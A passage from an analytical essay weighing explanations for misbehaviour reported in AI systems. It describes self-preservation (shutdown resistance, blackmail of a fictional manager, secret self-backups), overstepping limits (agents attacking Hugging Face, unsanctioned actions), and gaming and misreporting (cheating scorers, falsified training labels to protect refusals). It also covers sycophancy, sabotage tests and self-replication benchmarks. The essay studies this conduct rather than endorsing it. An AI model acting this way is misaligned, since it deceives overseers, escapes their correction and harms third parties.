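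The researchers made cheating much more likely by supplying the documents, since reinforcement can't strengthen a trick the model never tries. The 12 per cent figure therefore shows what can happen once a model has learned to cheat, not how often it happens in ordinary training. But the internet text used to train a model may well include descriptions of these tricks already.

### The characters in human text

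These results make more sense given that human text passes on human values, as Heylighen says, and also human vices. Pope thinks current models get their values much more from their data than from their design. Writers tend to give a character several vices, so characters who cheat often also lie and look out for themselves. A model that has learned to predict such characters may treat a reward for cheating as evidence about which sort of character it is supposed to be.

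*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found signs of this inside GPT-4o. One pattern of activity, which the researchers call a "toxic persona" feature, responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters and was more active in the models they had trained to cheat. The models had also learned their better character from human text, and the researchers found that training on only a few hundred harmless examples could make a badly behaved model behave well again.

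It is hard to know whether to call any of this a drive. A motive that a few hundred examples can remove isn't much like hunger, which lasts a lifetime. In the Anthropic experiment, ordinary preference tuning made the model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Drexler expects learned behaviour to depend on context in this way. This dependence also means that developers who test a model only by talking to it could easily miss the problem.

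*From personas to intentions* suggests using a model's behaviour, its explanations and traces of its internal activity to infer the principles it seems to follow. This would need situations in which different motives lead to different actions. The most informative ones, such as a real chance to seize power, are too dangerous to create, so researchers have to invent situations and hope the model believes they are real.

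## What trained systems have done and what it says about their drives

Since 2025, AI systems have ignored shutdown orders and blackmailed fictional managers in tests, and hundreds of AI agents have attacked a real company. At least four explanations are possible. The systems could have drives of their own, such as a wish to survive. They could be doing whatever an assigned task seems to require, as Russell's coffee robot does. They could be repeating habits that earned rewards in training. Or they could be continuing a story the way a human writer would.

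All four explanations can account for the same behaviour, so to tell them apart researchers have to change one detail of the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a system that has resisted being shut down.

| What changes | Wish to survive | Means to a task | Habit from rewards | Story from human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown comes after the task is finished | Still resists | Has no reason to resist | Resists if the situation resembles its training | Resists if the scene suggests a rebellious machine |
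| The order to stop clearly overrides the task | Still resists | Obeys | May carry on anyway | Obeys unless the scene suggests rebellion |
| The same threat comes in a dull setting without any drama | Still resists | Still resists | Resists if the situation resembles its training | Has little reason to resist |

A system could have several of these motives at once, and one that wanted to survive might hide it.

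### Ignoring a shutdown order

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. Some models prevented the shutdown and went on answering. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, did this between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

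The researchers then told the models to accept being shut down. GPT-5's resistance rate fell to zero and o3's to 2 per cent, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. When they added that it should stop even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when they told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

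GPT-5 and o3 seem to have resisted shutdown because it was an obstacle to their task. Their instructions were to solve problems, and at first didn't say that stopping mattered more. A wish to survive wouldn't normally disappear because of one extra sentence saying so.

A team at Google DeepMind ran a more revealing version with three leading models. When the team added an explanation of how to shut down, all resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team instead told the models that they were being shut down so they could be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. An animal that fears death would struggle harder if it learned this. Unless the models were hiding something, their obedience is good evidence that they weren't trying to survive.

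Grok 4 is harder to explain, because it usually kept going after a fairly clear order to stop. Training that rewarded finished tasks may have left it with a habit of finishing them, which would explain this behaviour without assuming any fear of being switched off. xAI could check by running the test on copies of the model saved at different points in training. If resistance appeared only after the stage that rewarded finished tasks, this would support the habit explanation.

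Thorstad has four criticisms of the study as evidence for catastrophic risk. First, nothing harmful would have followed if a model had kept solving maths problems. Second, it was one study of one task. Third, the resistance that survived further instructions came largely from one of the thirteen models, and he thinks the results for the other twelve could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. Fourth, DeepMind's clearer instructions removed resistance altogether in the models it tested. These are fair reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the study, but the first matters less here because a harmless task can still reveal a drive.

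### Blackmail and the pull of a good story

In Anthropic's best-known test, a model had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a manager planned to shut the model down at five o'clock and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent.

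Anthropic wrote that such behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning" and not from confusion, in a passage that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints. Anthropic also said it knew of no such cases in real use at the time. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so 96 per cent isn't an estimate of how often a model would do this in an ordinary office.

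Some models still blackmailed the manager in a version of the test where their replacement would share their goal. The replacement could have done the task, so it is hard to explain the blackmail as only a way to get the task done. It might instead reflect a drive to survive, or the models might have been acting out a story.

Krier and Boudry favour the explanation that the model was continuing a story. Language models learn from text by people who lie and scheme, so they produce deception where a human author would. Krier argues that a model given a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write. The emails do read like a thriller, with a secret affair, a deadline and a machine under threat.

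Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the manager in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. If the models were simply playing along with a plot, we might expect the second rate to be at least as high as the first. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that altered a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never used blackmail in the original scenario, but its rate rose to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed the activity that represents being in a test.

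Krier could answer that the well-behaved AI that passes a safety test is also a familiar character, so a model that recognises a test plays that part instead. This may be true, but if the story explanation covers both good and bad behaviour, it needs to predict which one will occur.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has designed two tests that could help show whether a model has settled values of its own or mostly continues whatever story it is in. In the first, the model works on safety research while testers watch for unprompted sabotage. In the second, the model starts partway through a sabotage attempt, with the earlier reasoning and actions already in place. A model that mostly continues the story should sabotage far more often in the second test, while a model with settled values should behave similarly in both. The institute has used both tests on Claude Mythos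 Preview and three other Claude models.

### What newer models tried to protect

Anthropic has since made substantial progress against blackmail in its original scenario. Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures in 2026 models by having an AI auditor play out many imaginary workplace scenarios. They kept adjusting the scenarios until they found bad behaviour, so the rates of bad behaviour they found aren't a fair basis for ranking the models.

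One of their cases looks a lot like self-preservation. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played an agent whose instructions told it to accept a shutdown gracefully. When its operator asked it to wrap up its work, it wrote that it first needed to back itself up because "I can't risk being deleted". It copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make copies. When the operator told it to remove the backup, Gemini removed the public request but secretly made another copy.

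Gemini made secret copies to save itself, which didn't serve its assigned task of stopping. But this was a single case from a deliberate search, and the researchers had based the scenario on a real agent that publicly attacked someone who rejected its work. Gemini may have been playing the rebellious machine that fits such a story, rather than trying to survive. The researchers could test this by giving it an equally final shutdown at the end of some routine bookkeeping. If it still made secret copies, the story explanation would look much weaker.

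In a different scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted to protect another model. A fictional research team planned to change that model's training in a way Gemini thought would leave the model unable to withdraw its consent. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Eleven other models interfered secretly only once in a combined 220 runs, though many of them openly paused or changed the experiment without permission. Gemini mentioned suspecting a test in 12 of its runs, more than any other model, but it secretly sabotaged the experiment about as often in the runs where it didn't mention a suspicion.

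The best evidence about motives comes from an experiment in which researchers asked models to label 18 transcripts as compliant or non-compliant. In each transcript, Claude had refused an order to help either distress AI systems or conduct political surveillance, so the correct label was always non-compliant. The researchers varied only what they said would happen to the labels.

| Use of the labels | Wrong labels from Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels from Claude Opus 4.8 |
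|---|---|---|
| The correct label will train future models not to refuse | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| The correct label will strengthen refusals in future models | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The models saw the same transcripts in both conditions, so poor understanding can't explain the difference. They gave wrong labels mainly when the right ones would have trained away behaviour they approved of. In some of its reasoning, Opus 4.8 objected to training "future versions of me" to behave differently. This resembles one of the aims on Bostrom's list, keeping one's present goals, which a system could have without any interest in staying switched on.

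This preference most likely comes from Claude's training. Models from four other companies gave wrong labels 1 to 14 per cent of the time, though the researchers had picked issues that matter particularly to Claude. Anthropic's training seems to have made its models object to certain things, and those models then tried to prevent further training from removing the objections.

Clearer instructions usually overrode the preference. With a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label only 6.7 per cent of the time, though in 76 per cent of calls it gave no valid label, mostly because it refused. When the researchers offered an official way to decline, Claude models mostly took it, but some still gave wrong labels, up to 27 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model that only wanted to avoid taking part could have declined, so these cases are harder to explain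 without a preference about what happens to future models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for each other, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

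According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days, and about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

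The agents soon worked out how to produce the proof without breaking in. But they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject proof they had got the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so they could have got full marks by submitting the proof they had. Instead, they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

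METR used an AI system to read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and classify their reasons. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
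| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the software it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. The analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models involved and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about. Even so, 97 out of 100 is a large majority, and it fits what the agents did.

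One of Boudry's readers called the attack "functional self-preservation". If that means the agents tried to keep their own runs going, much of what they did is evidence against it. Some did experiments that could crash their own runs, because the results would help the others. One agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to sacrifice itself for information about the scorer. It reasoned that it had probably failed anyway and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Agents near the end of their runs passed their notes to others.

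A honeybee worker also dies for others that carry its genes, so self-sacrifice alone doesn't rule out a drive to help one's own kind. But nobody has shown that these agents went through selection that would produce such a drive. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so a simpler possibility is that these agents were applying that habit to others they weren't supposed to talk to.

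A reader commenting on a forum's repost of an essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence offered another simple explanation, that the system was just "trying very hard to complete the task".

In the essay itself, one of METR's investigators calls the attack a "major warning shot". The comment explains the agents' persistence, but the instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, so cheating could get the score without completing the task that OpenAI had set.

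That makes a habit learned from rewards the most convincing explanation. Such a habit would also explain why the agents worked hard to fake the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to change their recorded reasoning, even though a scorer with the full record could have read both. OpenAI tries not to train models on their written reasoning, and METR suggests that the agents may have learned in training to disregard whether scorers could read it.

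The story explanation fits this case less well, because the attack took days of technical work against real computers and nobody had given the agents a plot about a robot uprising. Some of the agents' private reasoning did read like science fiction, though. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the others, and many reasoned about helping the "collective".

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner and politely ask for access, because it saw this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system).

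The email would have gone out with login details that the agents had found on a hacked system. However, these scruples rarely changed what the agents did. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. METR's search found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

OpenAI could test the reward explanation by repeating the exercise with full marks for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If the attacks stopped, the agents were probably pursuing the score. METR couldn't run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause.

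### Smaller incidents and the ability to spread

Agents have also exceeded their authority on a smaller scale. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its cyber tests, spread across 10 of the runs. If agents take such actions mostly after permitted methods have failed, they are probably looking for a way to finish the task. If they take them just as often when the task is going well, a general habit or a separate goal becomes a more likely explanation.

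AISI also tests whether models have the abilities needed to copy themselves. Its RepliBench tests (2025) cover getting money and computing power, obtaining a copy of a model's parameters, installing the copy on another machine, and keeping it running there. The best of the first five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. By December 2025, AISI reported that two models were succeeding more than 60 per cent of the time. It had seen no model try to copy itself unprompted, and thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

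In these tests, people tell the model to copy itself, so a high score is evidence of ability but not of a drive to spread. Better evidence of such a drive would be a model that copied itself without instructions when copies didn't help with its task. The closest case is the Gemini backup, though Gemini copied only its memory files. Müller and colleagues consider the ability worrying even without the drive.

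In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This description fits an overeager assistant as well as a system with plans of its own. Testers could tell them apart by checking whether the model takes extra access only when a task calls for it, or also when no task does.

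Whatever its motive, OpenAI noticed an unwanted trait and kept that version from the public, just as a breeder wouldn't sell a dog that bites. The decision supports Boudry's claim that people still control which systems spread. But OpenAI's own training had produced the trait, and the company discovered it only by testing the model.

### Signs that breeding works

AI systems have also become more like what people select for. Boudry points out that companies, customers and regulators all push for obedient and helpful systems, and that the results are often annoyingly cautious and sycophantic. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, is a good sign that people are doing the selecting. Blind competition would give an animal little reason to flatter strangers, but when people rate a system's answers, their ratings reward it for pleasing them.

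In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using training based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. Selection for approval had quickly produced a model that sought approval, or at least behaved that way. OpenAI had wanted a helpful model, but the ratings rewarded something slightly different. Researchers can test how rigid such a habit is by having users ask for harsh criticism. If the model then criticises freely, it is responding to what each user wants rather than flattering everyone.

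Boudry also cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition between AI companies has improved alignment, because pressure to release new models has given companies a strong incentive to build better alignment tools. Models have scored better on alignment tests over time, and the fall in Claude's blackmail rate is also consistent with his argument.

Progress varies a lot between companies. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. The newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Lynch and colleagues found that, in a fraud scenario, DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The way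 they searched for failures may also have affected these differences.

This variation between models roughly fits Boudry's dog-breeding analogy, since different breeders produce different animals. Capable systems don't all seem to be converging on the same drives. But the variation also means the market doesn't reliably make every model safer, and a customer who wants a less scrupulous model can find one.

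A higher alignment score could also mean that a model has got better at recognising tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to 7 per cent when researchers suppressed this recognition, which suggests that the original zero was partly due to it. If that were the only correction needed, most of the improvement over Claude Opus 4, which had a rate of 96 per cent, would still be real.

AI may make this kind of breeding much faster. In an Anthropic study from August 2026, automated researchers mitigated ten target failures in models. This supports the view that developers can remove bad traits once they find them. However, the researchers had targets to work on, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face had found ways to misbehave that OpenAI hadn't planned for. Automated researchers also need labels that identify the behaviour to remove, and in the labelling experiment Claude models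 sometimes falsified the labels to protect behaviour they liked.
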